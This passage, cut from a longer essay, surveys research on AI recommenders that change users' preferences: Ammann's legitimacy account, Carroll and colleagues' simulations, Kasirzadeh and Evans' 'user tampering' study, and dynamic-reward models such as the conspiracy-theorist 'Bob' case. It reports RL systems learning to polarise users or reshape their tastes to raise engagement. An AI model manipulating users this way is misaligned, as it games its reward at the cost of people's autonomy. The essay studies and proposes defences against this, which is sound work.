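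Some philosophers try to avoid such problems by asking what a person would want if she had full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions themselves depend on meta-preferences. Someone who believes her true preferences emerge in emotional moments, for example, would reject a calm, well-informed version of herself as the judge. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they don't give a rule for weighing the two.

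### Changes that a person can't stop or didn't choose

One reader compared some changes of values to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The person can't correct course once she has started, but the change could still be acceptable if she approves of it now and would approve with more knowledge and more time to think. The reader therefore wanted to separate legitimacy, which concerns the process, from acceptability, which also depends on the person's opinion.

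Ammann saw the appeal of this, since a person can sometimes be better off committing to a change for a while. But she doubted that a person has a single better-informed self to consult. There may be several who disagree, which is also a problem for proposals to require agreement among all of a person's possible selves. Even if there were only one, nobody would know what that self would approve of. Part of the reader's example fits Ammann's standard, because someone who steps onto the bridge knowing that she can't turn back has made her own choice, as people do when they decide to have a child.

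Another reader tested several simple rules and found a counterexample to each. The first was that a change is illegitimate if it comes from physically altering the brain, as when an iron rod through the skull changes someone's personality. But antidepressants also act on the brain and can change what a person cares about, and few people would call that illegitimate. Perhaps the difference is that patients take them voluntarily. But a patient might agree to take a pill without knowing that it would make her psychotic, so she would have to consent to the effects as well as to the pill.

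He then imagined a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. A gentle person might accept one, knowing exactly what it does. She would then mind murder slightly less, so she would be more willing to take the next pill. After fifty pills she would be halfway to being a mass murderer, although she chose each one freely. She could sign a contract beforehand limiting what her later self may do, but her later self might object to it. The reader did not know whether enforcing the contract would be legitimate.

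The pill shows that the ability to correct course is worth little if the change also removes the wish to use it. The woman can physically stop at any time, but each pill weakens her reason for stopping. A video feed could have a milder version of this effect if each jazz video made Finley more eager for the next one and less interested in anything else. Some of what is wrong with the pill, though, is that murder is bad, and an account of legitimate process is not meant to cover that. Ammann herself says that self-determination does not clarify everything we need to know about legitimacy.

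She wants to test her account on parenting and education, which look difficult for it. A small child doesn't choose her language, her religion or the music at home, and can hardly redirect her upbringing. If the standard applied to children as it does to Daniel, most people's earliest values would be illegitimate. Parents can't avoid the problem by passing on no values, because neglect shapes a child too. A plausible repair would be to judge parents by how well they prepare the child to question her values later. By this measure, a father would do well if he took his daughter to jazz concerts and let her give them up at twelve, but not if he taught her that people who dislike jazz are wicked.

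Adults also have less control over their values than they may think. Another reader said that selfish and powerful people caused much past value change, for example by stirring up nationalism, and suggested that employers have instilled the desire for professional success. Ammann agreed and replied that people cannot judge legitimacy from outside their own time and ideology. She said the best hope is to find processes that occasionally let people see past these limits.

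Ammann's standard also forbids some changes that most people would welcome. She imagines a button that would make everyone opposed to war. Pressing it would be illegitimate unless the process somehow allowed everyone to back out. She concedes that her standard has limited ambition and will sometimes rule out changes that would be good from many points of view. She accepts this because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. Someone who wanted everyone to be obedient could also claim that people would be better off if he pressed a button that made them so.

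### Why preventing a change can be wrong

If Daniel's change was legitimate, that doesn't necessarily mean he had a right to it. His friend would not have wronged him by going to the next concert without him. But Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change becomes wrong at least when a society does it systematically or arbitrarily.

Suppose a government bans people from taking up music they did not grow up with. Ammann argues that this would be wrong because it would violate two kinds of freedom. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free when nobody can exercise arbitrary power over them. For Charles Taylor, freedom includes the extent to which a person has shaped her own life. Ammann adds that anyone who wants to remain able to revise her own values has reason to want the same for others, and that people designing a society without knowing their own place in it would probably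 protect this ability. A further reason, from John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should stay able to change their minds.

A change of values can also become less likely without any ban. Ammann builds on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a number or a precise rule, they pay more attention to what the number or rule covers and less to what it leaves out. A student who aims for high grades may stop noticing what makes her curious, and so have few chances to discover that curiosity matters to her. Ammann doesn't want to abolish grades, which let people compare work in subjects as different as mathematics and history, but she worries that people lose the chance to notice what their measures leave out.

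She expects AI systems to strengthen this effect. If a company uses one to sort job applications by its existing criteria, the system may reject an unusual applicant whom a human reader would have found interesting, and the company never learns that its criteria were too narrow. An assistant that suggests hobbies could do the same to a person. If Daniel had relied on one after his first concert, it might have recorded that he was bored and never suggested jazz again. It would have served his preferences accurately but kept his tastes as they were that evening, which is a form of lock-in. Nobody would have coerced him, and he probably wouldn't have complained, because he might never have known what he missed.

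### Why an incentive doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a piano-teaching app is trained by reinforcement learning and earns a point for every pupil who is still playing after a year. Pupils who come to love the piano are more likely to keep playing, so the app could have a strong incentive to change their values. The change could still be as legitimate as Daniel's, because the pupils signed up hoping to enjoy playing, the app explains what each exercise is for, and they can skip a piece or stop altogether.

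But training with the same reward could lead the app to send messages that make pupils feel guilty about missing a day. If love of music keeps 60 out of 100 pupils and guilt keeps 70, training will favour guilt. The app has an incentive to influence its pupils in both cases, and the reward does not distinguish the legitimate method from the illegitimate one.

Institutions often change what people want on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of public health campaigns against smoking, which treat the desire to smoke as a product of misinformation and addiction. The paper regards such efforts as a necessary response to distorted preferences. This justification works only if someone can tell which preferences are distorted, and a government could misuse it to change any preference it disliked. *Constructive Alignment* holds designers responsible for how people form their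 preferences as well as for the outcomes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging AI systems by standards appropriate to their social roles, partly because it is unclear what it means to serve a person's preferences when those preferences change. A piano teacher's role includes helping pupils to care about music, but a weather app's role doesn't include making people care about sunshine. A rule that allowed only the changes that would have happened without the system would exclude much good teaching.

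A system can also cause an illegitimate change that it has no incentive to cause. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the usual accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which is missing in many cases where an algorithm selects what people see. He bases his objection instead on autonomy, which requires that a person's reasons for acting fit with her commitments and plans for her life. He argues that social media algorithms invite users to act for reasons cut off from those commitments, and that this creates wrongful risks even if nobody intends them.

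If Finley's recommender is myopic, it gains nothing from the taste for jazz that Finley will have next month. But Finley may have watched the videos compulsively, late at night, while wanting to stop and sleep. Finley would then have a complaint under Ammann's standard, even though the influence was accidental.

Ammann counts the platform's commercial motives, among other things, against Finley's case. By her own standard, they should matter only if they made it harder for Finley to reflect or change course. If a public library's recommender led to the same compulsive viewing, Finley would have the same complaint against the library. The motives matter more when choosing a remedy. If a platform's objective rewards it for changing Finley, engineers may be able to reduce the influence by changing that objective. If the influence is accidental, they would probably have to change which videos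 Finley sees or how easily Finley can turn them off.

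## Simulated recommenders trained for long-term engagement

A company that looks for harmful changes in its users only after releasing a recommender may be unable to reverse them. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate preference changes before release, judge whether they are acceptable, and train the recommender to avoid the ones that aren't. Their slides for a talk on the paper include the example of a group of users whose preferences could end up closer to sensationalised news or to dry journalism, depending on the recommender they use. The researchers tested their proposal on simulated users because they couldn't directly observe real people's preferences to check the estimates.

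### Tastes as directions on a circle

In the simulation, each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The users all start near 130°. If 80° stands for dry journalism and 270° for sensational news, a user at exactly 130° has an engagement of 0.64 with dry journalism and −0.77 with sensational news.

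At each step, the recommender shows a feed and the user must pick one item. She tends to pick items that match her taste, but her choices are partly random. By design, they are less random when her taste is around 80°, and much less random when it is around 270°. If half the feed matches her taste exactly and the other half is at right angles to it, she picks a match 73% of the time at 80° and 98% of the time at 270°. A user who has moved to 270° is therefore easier to predict, and her engagement is higher.

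Users' tastes also change, following a model that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user tends to adopt tastes that would let her enjoy the next feed she expects, and she expects it to resemble the most common items in her current feed. If a recommender shows her more sensational news than she wants, it loses some engagement now, but her taste shifts towards 270°, where later feeds get more engagement. Reinforcement learning (RL) can learn this strategy, whereas myopic training doesn't count the later gains.

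### Estimating tastes from clicks

A platform can record what it showed users and what they chose, but it can't observe their preferences directly. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns this estimate into a prediction of their next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices the simulated users made.

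The network can then simulate how users would respond to an unreleased recommender. The recommender picks a feed, the network simulates the user's choice, and the computer adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. The researchers used this method to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that shows random items, and the prediction closely resembled the actual change. This was a fairly easy test, because half the training histories came from a recommender that was random most of the time.

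The method depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. Someone who clicks on half the sensational headlines she sees may like them moderately and choose carefully, or love them and click carelessly. The network's estimates remained good when the rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew. Its predictions of clicks also got worse, which a real company could notice.

Existing users pose another problem, because earlier recommenders may already have changed them. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which switching on the social network X's algorithmic feed moved users' political views to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. A company therefore can't find out what its users would have been like without its algorithm just by turning it off. Carroll and colleagues instead estimated each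 user's starting taste from her later choices, then simulated a different history from that point. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the others.

### Natural preference shifts

A company can know how far people's tastes would move without knowing whether the movement is acceptable. The researchers chose some changes they trusted to be fairly harmless, which they called safe shifts, rather than trying to define good changes. They then flagged recommenders that took users far from these shifts.

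One comparison is with the user's initial preferences, because the simplest safe shift is no change at all. Tastes also change without a recommender, so the researchers added a comparison with natural preference shifts, meaning how the user's preferences would have developed without the system. Ideally, these shifts would be measured in a user who could see all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers approximated the shifts with a recommender that shows random items.

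They measured the distance from a safe shift by comparing the user's engagement with the items she picked (E) to the value of those items by her initial preferences (I) and by her natural preferences (N). The distances are E − I and E − N. Suppose her taste has moved to 270° and she picks a sensational story, so E is 1. If her initial taste was at 130°, I is −0.77, and if her taste would naturally have moved to 80°, N is −0.98.

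The researchers then subtracted these distances from the reward in training:

E − a(E − I) − b(E − N) = (1 − a − b)E + aI + bN

The weights a and b set the size of the penalty. The experiments set both to one third, which gave E, I and N equal weight. The penalised recommender therefore does best by showing items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked if she had seen a random feed.

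### The scores under exact evaluation

The researchers first trained and scored the recommenders with full access to how the simulated users' preferences developed. The scores are totals for each user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The published sums differ slightly from the row totals because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement (E) | Value by initial preferences (I) | Value by natural preferences (N) | Sum |
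|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement, 7.49. But the items users picked had almost no value by their initial preferences and negative value by their natural preferences. A company that measured only engagement would have chosen this recommender. The recommender concentrated users' tastes around one point on the circle, whereas under the random recommender they stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite point.

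The myopic recommender also shifted its users' preferences. Their engagement was 5.71, but the same items were worth only 2.01 by their natural preferences. This gap of 3.70 is about 43% of the RL recommender's gap of 8.58. The myopic recommender's influence was accidental, so in this simulation, removing the incentive to influence users left a large part of the problem in place.

Penalised RL kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, although its score of 5.28 is about 30% below the 7.49 of unpenalised RL. The score is about 8% below that of the unpenalised myopic recommender, so a company already using a myopic system would lose much less engagement by switching than one using unpenalised RL.

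Under penalised RL, the recommended items scored higher by the users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). The users had changed somewhat, but the recommender chose items that better suited their old tastes. The "distance" from their initial preferences is then negative, so the penalty term rewards the recommender for serving those old tastes. This is close to lock-in, and the researchers warn that relying on initial preferences alone could produce a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

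A real company would have to train and score its recommender using estimated preferences. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the network's simulated users, penalised RL still scored far better than unpenalised RL, with true sums of 15.52 and 3.36. The network estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but gave the harmful, unpenalised recommender more than twice its true score, perhaps because few of the network's training histories resembled what that recommender did. A company could therefore use such estimates to compare recommenders, but releasing one simply because its estimated score was above some threshold would be risky.

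### What the simulation assumed

The researchers built the attraction to 270° into the simulation. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not all real settings are like this. The experiment therefore shows that RL can find and use an opportunity to change preferences, but not that real people's choices become more predictable at any particular taste.

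The penalised recommender's high sum is also weak evidence that the penalty works, because the recommender was trained to increase the same three quantities that make up the sum. A measure not used in training would give stronger evidence. For example, researchers could ask people a few months later whether they were glad about how their tastes had changed, which isn't possible with simulated users.

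### User tampering

Carroll and colleagues' recommender drew users towards a particular taste. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a less direct method, in which the recommender shows people political posts they dislike so that they will click more on posts they like.

"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to increase her long-term engagement. The paper's test compares what the recommender has learned with what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. If the two would lead to different recommendations in any situation, the recommender is exploiting user tampering. A recommender that influences people but hasn't learned to use that influence would pass the test.

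In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The population also includes a moderate left user, a centrist and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts grows by some factor, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts the same way. This rule simplifies findings that contact with opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

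The recommender learned a three-phase strategy, which the researchers observed over 10,000 test runs for each user. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run showing left-wing and centrist posts to identify her preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist posts to the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change. The same phases appeared with users whose preferences differed from any in training.

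Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that the polarisation factor is above 1 on average, but the result depends heavily on its size. Suppose the recommender already knows that a user is strongly left-wing, and each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts are enough to raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. Those seven get about 0.7 clicks and the other 23 posts get 17.25, for a total of about 18, compared with 12 if she saw only left-wing posts. But if each right-wing post multiplied the chance by only 1.02, showing even one would reduce the expected total to 11.93, so tampering wouldn't increase clicks.

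A much cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per post. The researchers found it worrying that training repeatedly led to tampering even though this safer strategy did about as well. But the cruder strategy also polarised people, so some of its success probably came from influencing them by accident. About three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side. Each would raise a strong left user's chance of clicking by 10% of its current value, taking it from 40% to about 53%.

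The paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but its simulation represents only users' chances of clicking, and people can click on the same things for different reasons. In the paper's own example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but an article about national politics would appeal more to Alice. Similarly, a left-wing user might click on more left-wing posts after a week of right-wing ones because she is angry, even though her political values haven't changed.

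### Random feeds with real users

The random recommender is a good guide to natural preferences only if seeing random posts is similar to having no recommender. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with random posts, while 6 million others kept theirs.

Over a month, users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform, and a survey found that the most affected users switched to other apps. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users can't leave, because they must pick something from every feed. If a real user leaves, her later preferences partly reflect what other apps showed her, and those apps may also personalise their feeds.

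Random posts also have effects of their own. Kalra counted "toxic" posts, which in this study meant abusive political content aimed at India's Muslim minority. Among users who had previously seen very few, those with the personalised feed saw about 10 in a month and those with the random feed about 13. Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups afterwards, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. But if the random feed had made some users more hostile to Muslims, that hostility would have counted as a safe change under the natural-shift standard.

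This is some evidence that people are harder to change than the simulations assume. Kalra also estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. However, people had used the personalised feed before the experiment. If it had already changed their attitudes, a month of random posts might not have been enough to change them back.

Another field experiment shows that a company could easily mistake a change in its system for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary campaign can have lasting effects on engagement because the recommender learns from how users respond to it. Suppose a platform promotes cycling videos for a week and people watch many of them. The recommender raises its estimate of their interest and keeps showing them more cycling videos after the campaign ends. They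 then watch more cycling than before, even if they always liked it this much. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained could in principle distinguish a change in users from a change in recommendations, because it takes into account what each person was shown.

### Language models in place of users

Experiments on real people are slow, and platforms limit what researchers can change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations avoid these constraints but rely on assumptions that may not hold in the real world. Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules.

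*SimUSER* (2025) reports that simulated users of this kind came closer to matching the people they simulate in tests with films, books and video games. When the researchers used them to choose a recommender's settings, real users' engagement and satisfaction rose. But even if a simulated user imitates a person's present choices well, its tastes might change in ways that the person's wouldn't.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 customers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games over 15 rounds of recommendations. A language model wrote each customer's profile from a real purchase history. In each round, the customer picked one product from a list, and the recommender then retrained on everyone's choices. Every few rounds, the language model updated the profile to reflect the customer's picks.

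The researchers compared ordinary recommenders, which score each product separately, with newer ones that generate a product's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. The newer ones generally narrowed each customer's recommendations less and made different customers' recommendations similar more slowly. But these results measure only what customers were shown. The simulation had no group without a recommender, so it can't separate the recommender's effect on the profiles from changes that would have happened anyway. The researchers' instructions also require the updated profiles to stay anchored to the original ones, which partly determines how far a customer can change.

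### Good changes that the standard would block

The natural-shift standard can limit harm without anyone having to say which preferences are good. But it also penalises good changes that only the recommender would have caused. Carroll and colleagues accept this because no list of safe shifts will be complete.

Suppose a woman likes cookery videos and has no interest in astronomy. A recommender could show her a few short films about the moon, then some about the planets, until she loves astronomy. With a random feed, she would have seen one difficult lecture and stayed indifferent. Once she loves astronomy, each astronomy video is worth 1 by her current preferences but 0 by her initial and natural ones, a total of 1. A cookery video is worth 0.8 by all three, a total of 2.4. The penalised recommender therefore keeps showing her cookery, although she would eventually enjoy astronomy more.

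A standard that used only a user's initial preferences would be stricter than the natural-shift standard. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user becomes interested in politics of her own accord, a system that relies on an old model of her preferences will keep showing her very little of it. The natural-shift standard allows for such changes if they would also have happened with a random feed.

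The standard also doesn't account for how a change came about. If Daniel and Elsa would both have stayed indifferent to jazz with a random feed, their new love of it would get the same penalty, even though he developed it by listening and she developed it because a cult drugged her. The ideal version of the standard is closer to Ammann's, because it assumes a person with full control over how her preferences develop. The random recommender doesn't capture that control, since people have no more control over a random feed than over a personalised one.

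A designer could make the penalty smaller to leave room for new interests like astronomy, but that could also let through sensational videos. A series of such videos would get exactly the same scores as the astronomy films if it drew the woman in just as strongly and she would otherwise have been indifferent to it.

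## A system that could make its user a conspiracy theorist

The penalised recommender gave equal weight to a person's present, initial and natural preferences, but the simulation did not show whether those weights were right. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive selves should judge a system that can change them.

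The main example is a man called Bob. An AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he somehow came to believe them. But if the system converted him, he would want it to keep showing them to him, even if he later stopped believing them.

### A reward function that can change

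Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations that can arise, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads to each situation, and a reward function that scores the actions. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person it represents never changes.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with several, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in, and let the system's actions move her between these states. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Bob has two cognitive states, with these scores for each step:

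| | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he believes them at the next step, whether or not he did before. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. The original Bob and the converted Bob each score every step, including those when Bob is in the other state, so the original Bob objects to the system showing conspiracy theories even to a contented believer. The system should always leave Bob alone according to the original Bob's scores, but always show him conspiracy theories according to the converted Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no behaviour is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

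A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person rates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs, moods and hunger. Bob's scores could therefore change because his beliefs did, even if his values stayed the same. The researchers agree that it seems strange to treat a change in belief as a change in what someone wants, but they point out that current methods of learning rewards from people's choices and ratings don't separate the two.

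### How later approval outweighs the first objection

Suppose each step is a week, and the system maximises the total of Bob's weekly scores, each given at the time. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks does roughly this, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks.

Over one week, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Over two weeks, the original Bob's −100 and the converted Bob's +100 cancel out, so the total is 0, still less than the 20 for leaving him alone. Over three weeks, conversion wins by 100 to 30. The totals after H weeks are 100H − 200 and 10H, so the advantage keeps growing from then on. (An appendix to the paper lists Bob's case as one where influence is best at every horizon, which doesn't fit these scores.)

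If the original Bob objected more strongly, converting him would only require a longer horizon to produce a higher total score than leaving him alone. Even if he scored the first week at −10,000, a horizon of 113 weeks or more would be enough.

A defender of this objective could accept that conclusion and argue that if Bob really gains 100 points a week as a believer, converting him may benefit him. But this assumes that the original and converted Bobs' points measure the same thing and that points from different weeks can be added together. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Another defence is that the original Bob's objection should grow with the horizon, since he objects to everything that follows from the first week. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and each would keep raising his scores to outweigh the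 other's.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. With Bob's scores, the average favours conversion unless the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Anyone using this method would have to justify the weight they give the original Bob, and decide whether the converted Bob should get any, given that he will never exist if the system leaves Bob alone.

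### Influence relative to doing nothing

To decide whether a system has influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare a system with one that always does nothing. A system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different paths her reward functions could take over time. In symbols, if ξ is such a path, π is the system's way of choosing actions and π₀ is inaction, there is influence whenever

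P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every way of acting that is best under the objective influences her. If even one of the best ways of acting leaves her path unchanged, there is no incentive.

This definition is broader than the causal-diagram test, under which a system has an incentive only if it can gain through the change in the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that scores points only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing from anyone's preferences, but if its random behaviour happens to change them, their definition counts this as an incentive. They included such accidental side effects because these can be serious, as they were in the news simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

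Doing nothing is also hard to define for some systems, such as a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, the researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes might show it by default, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Longer horizons can help or harm

Researchers had disagreed about whether shorter horizons make systems safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

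First, a system trained over 10 steps can't learn a kind of influence that takes 20, such as making a user dependent on an app.

A system may also be able to influence someone but lose more than it gains by doing so over a short horizon, as with Bob over one or two weeks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, where the person can't return to the first once she has left it. If her long-run average score after the influence is higher than the best average available without it, the influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the gain recurs at every step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing her.

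The third effect works in the opposite direction, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score only in the short run. Suppose a trusting reader gives clickbait 8 points and ordinary news 5, but after one clickbait article she loses trust in the site and gives everything 1. Clickbait scores higher over one step, but over three steps, showing clickbait first scores 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while showing only news scores 15. The myopic system gains from the click but not from the lost trust, so that loss is an accidental side effect, though Carroll and colleagues would say the objective creates an incentive for influence.

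A longer horizon doesn't always eliminate clickbait. The best three-step plan is two news articles followed by clickbait, which scores 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, because the plan ends before the lost trust can lower the total. A system that makes a new three-step plan after every article never reaches that last step, so it keeps showing news.

Lengthening the horizon to prevent one kind of influence can make another kind worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues imagine a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which gives its recommender time to learn how to make users addicted. Testing one short horizon and one long one can also miss an incentive to influence users. In one of their examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence earns more in total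 for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive for it.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Changing the horizon doesn't decide who should judge, so the researchers compared eight objectives that do.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the system does to Bob | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self judges its own moment | Converts him if the horizon is at least three steps | The system gains by turning people into selves who are easier to please |
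| Final reward | The last self judges everything | Converts him, even over one step | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The first self judges everything | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he starts as one | Lock-in, and possibly a miserable later self |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | The system can't help people improve on their natural course, and may still influence them |
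| Constrained real-time reward | Each self judges its own moment, but the system may not change how the selves develop | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The present self judges the next step | Leaves the original Bob alone, but keeps a believer supplied | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on which Bob the designer picks | Someone must pick, and serving that self may still change the person |
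| Unanimity | Every self the system could bring about has a veto | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only option left |

The researchers call the last objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

Several methods described earlier each come close to one of these. Rewarding a recommender for clicks that the original reader would have made is a form of initial reward, and the path-specific objective resembles natural shifts reward. The matches are approximate because developers rarely specify whose evaluation they use when training real systems.

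Final reward is the easiest to exploit, because the system can gain by changing the values of the person who judges it. If it converts Bob, the converted Bob scores even the first step at +100, while the original Bob would have given +10 for being left alone. This is a problem for the usual argument for final reward, which is that people judge better in hindsight.

A designer who includes Bob's cognitive state in the description of the situation and uses a single reward function must still choose whether to score the first week with the original Bob's −100, the converted Bob's +100 or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues prove that once she has chosen an objective, she can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward, but this doesn't help her choose the objective.

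### Locking a person in

Initial reward protects Bob if the system first meets him before he becomes a believer. But if he already believes when they first meet, the system earns 100 points a step by keeping him a believer. If he then loses his belief by chance, the system converts him again, even though Bob as a non-believer scores this at −100.

Discussions of "value lock-in" have mostly been about whether advanced AI might hold whole societies to one set of values. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to a system that unnaturally keeps a single person in one state. Asking the person again periodically may not end the lock-in. If the company surveys Bob every year and retrains the system on his answers, he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time, because the system has kept him a believer.

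Lock-in can also prevent a change before it starts. The researchers describe a player in the cooking game *Overcooked* who cares about the score and about delivering finished soups, but has no interest in carrying onions. They assume that doing a task makes her enjoy it more, so that after carrying one onion she would like both tasks equally. She wanders across the kitchen, finds nothing to do there and decides to carry an onion back, which would help the team. A robot partner that serves her initial preferences has a reason to block her, without asking whether she wants to try the task, because she might start spending time on onions. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to encourage the change. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys carrying onions can get more enjoyment, and the robot may block the plates until she carries onions and learns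 to like it.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model lock-in in people whose social conditions keep changing. Each person in their model has an assistant with a record of her values. She learns from her surroundings, but the assistant pulls her towards its record, which is always somewhat out of date. In the simplest version, with one person and conditions that change at a steady speed, her values end up trailing those that suit the conditions by

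v(α + λ) / (λw)

Here v is the speed of change, w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With the simulations' default values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, she trails by 0.04 without an assistant. With an assistant at the default values of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, she trails by 0.08. If α rises to 0.5, she trails by 0.24.

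The gap between her values and the assistant's record is v/λ, or 0.02 in both cases with an assistant. Because this gap doesn't depend on the strength of the pull, an assistant that pulls harder looks just as well matched to her, even as both of them fall further behind. The researchers call this a trust trap. In a simulation with a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using them, while those with weaker assistants recovered quickly. Updating the record faster reduced the problem.

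The result that an assistant slows people down by pulling them towards their past is almost an assumption of the model. The more informative result is that users might not notice. It would be useful to know whether real assistants do this, since one that introduced its user to new ideas could have the opposite effect.

### The would-be poet

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can still gain by changing them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though poetry wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he never tries. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would come to dislike living as a poet and would then score each further step at −10.

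Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. His earlier self, who wanted to be a poet, would approve, but Derek no longer wants that. The researchers point out that in examples like this, the assistant should do the same thing however unhappy the later self is.

The assistant is rewarded for Derek's being a poet, and his new dislike of poetry is a side effect that adds nothing to the reward. A causal diagram would therefore show no incentive to control his preferences, even though every best course of action changes them. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so the outcome is still judged by the preferences he had as a dreamer. Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone, though it converts Bob.

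Some people would side with the young Derek, since an ambition can be worth pursuing even if it makes a person less happy. But on Ammann's standard, Derek's complaint would be strongest if he told the assistant that he wanted to give up and it kept pushing him because his earlier self had wanted it to. If it had encouraged him for a year and then accepted his decision to stop, he would still have been able to change course.

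### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed the unanimity rule to allow good influence without having to define it. A system may act only in ways that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

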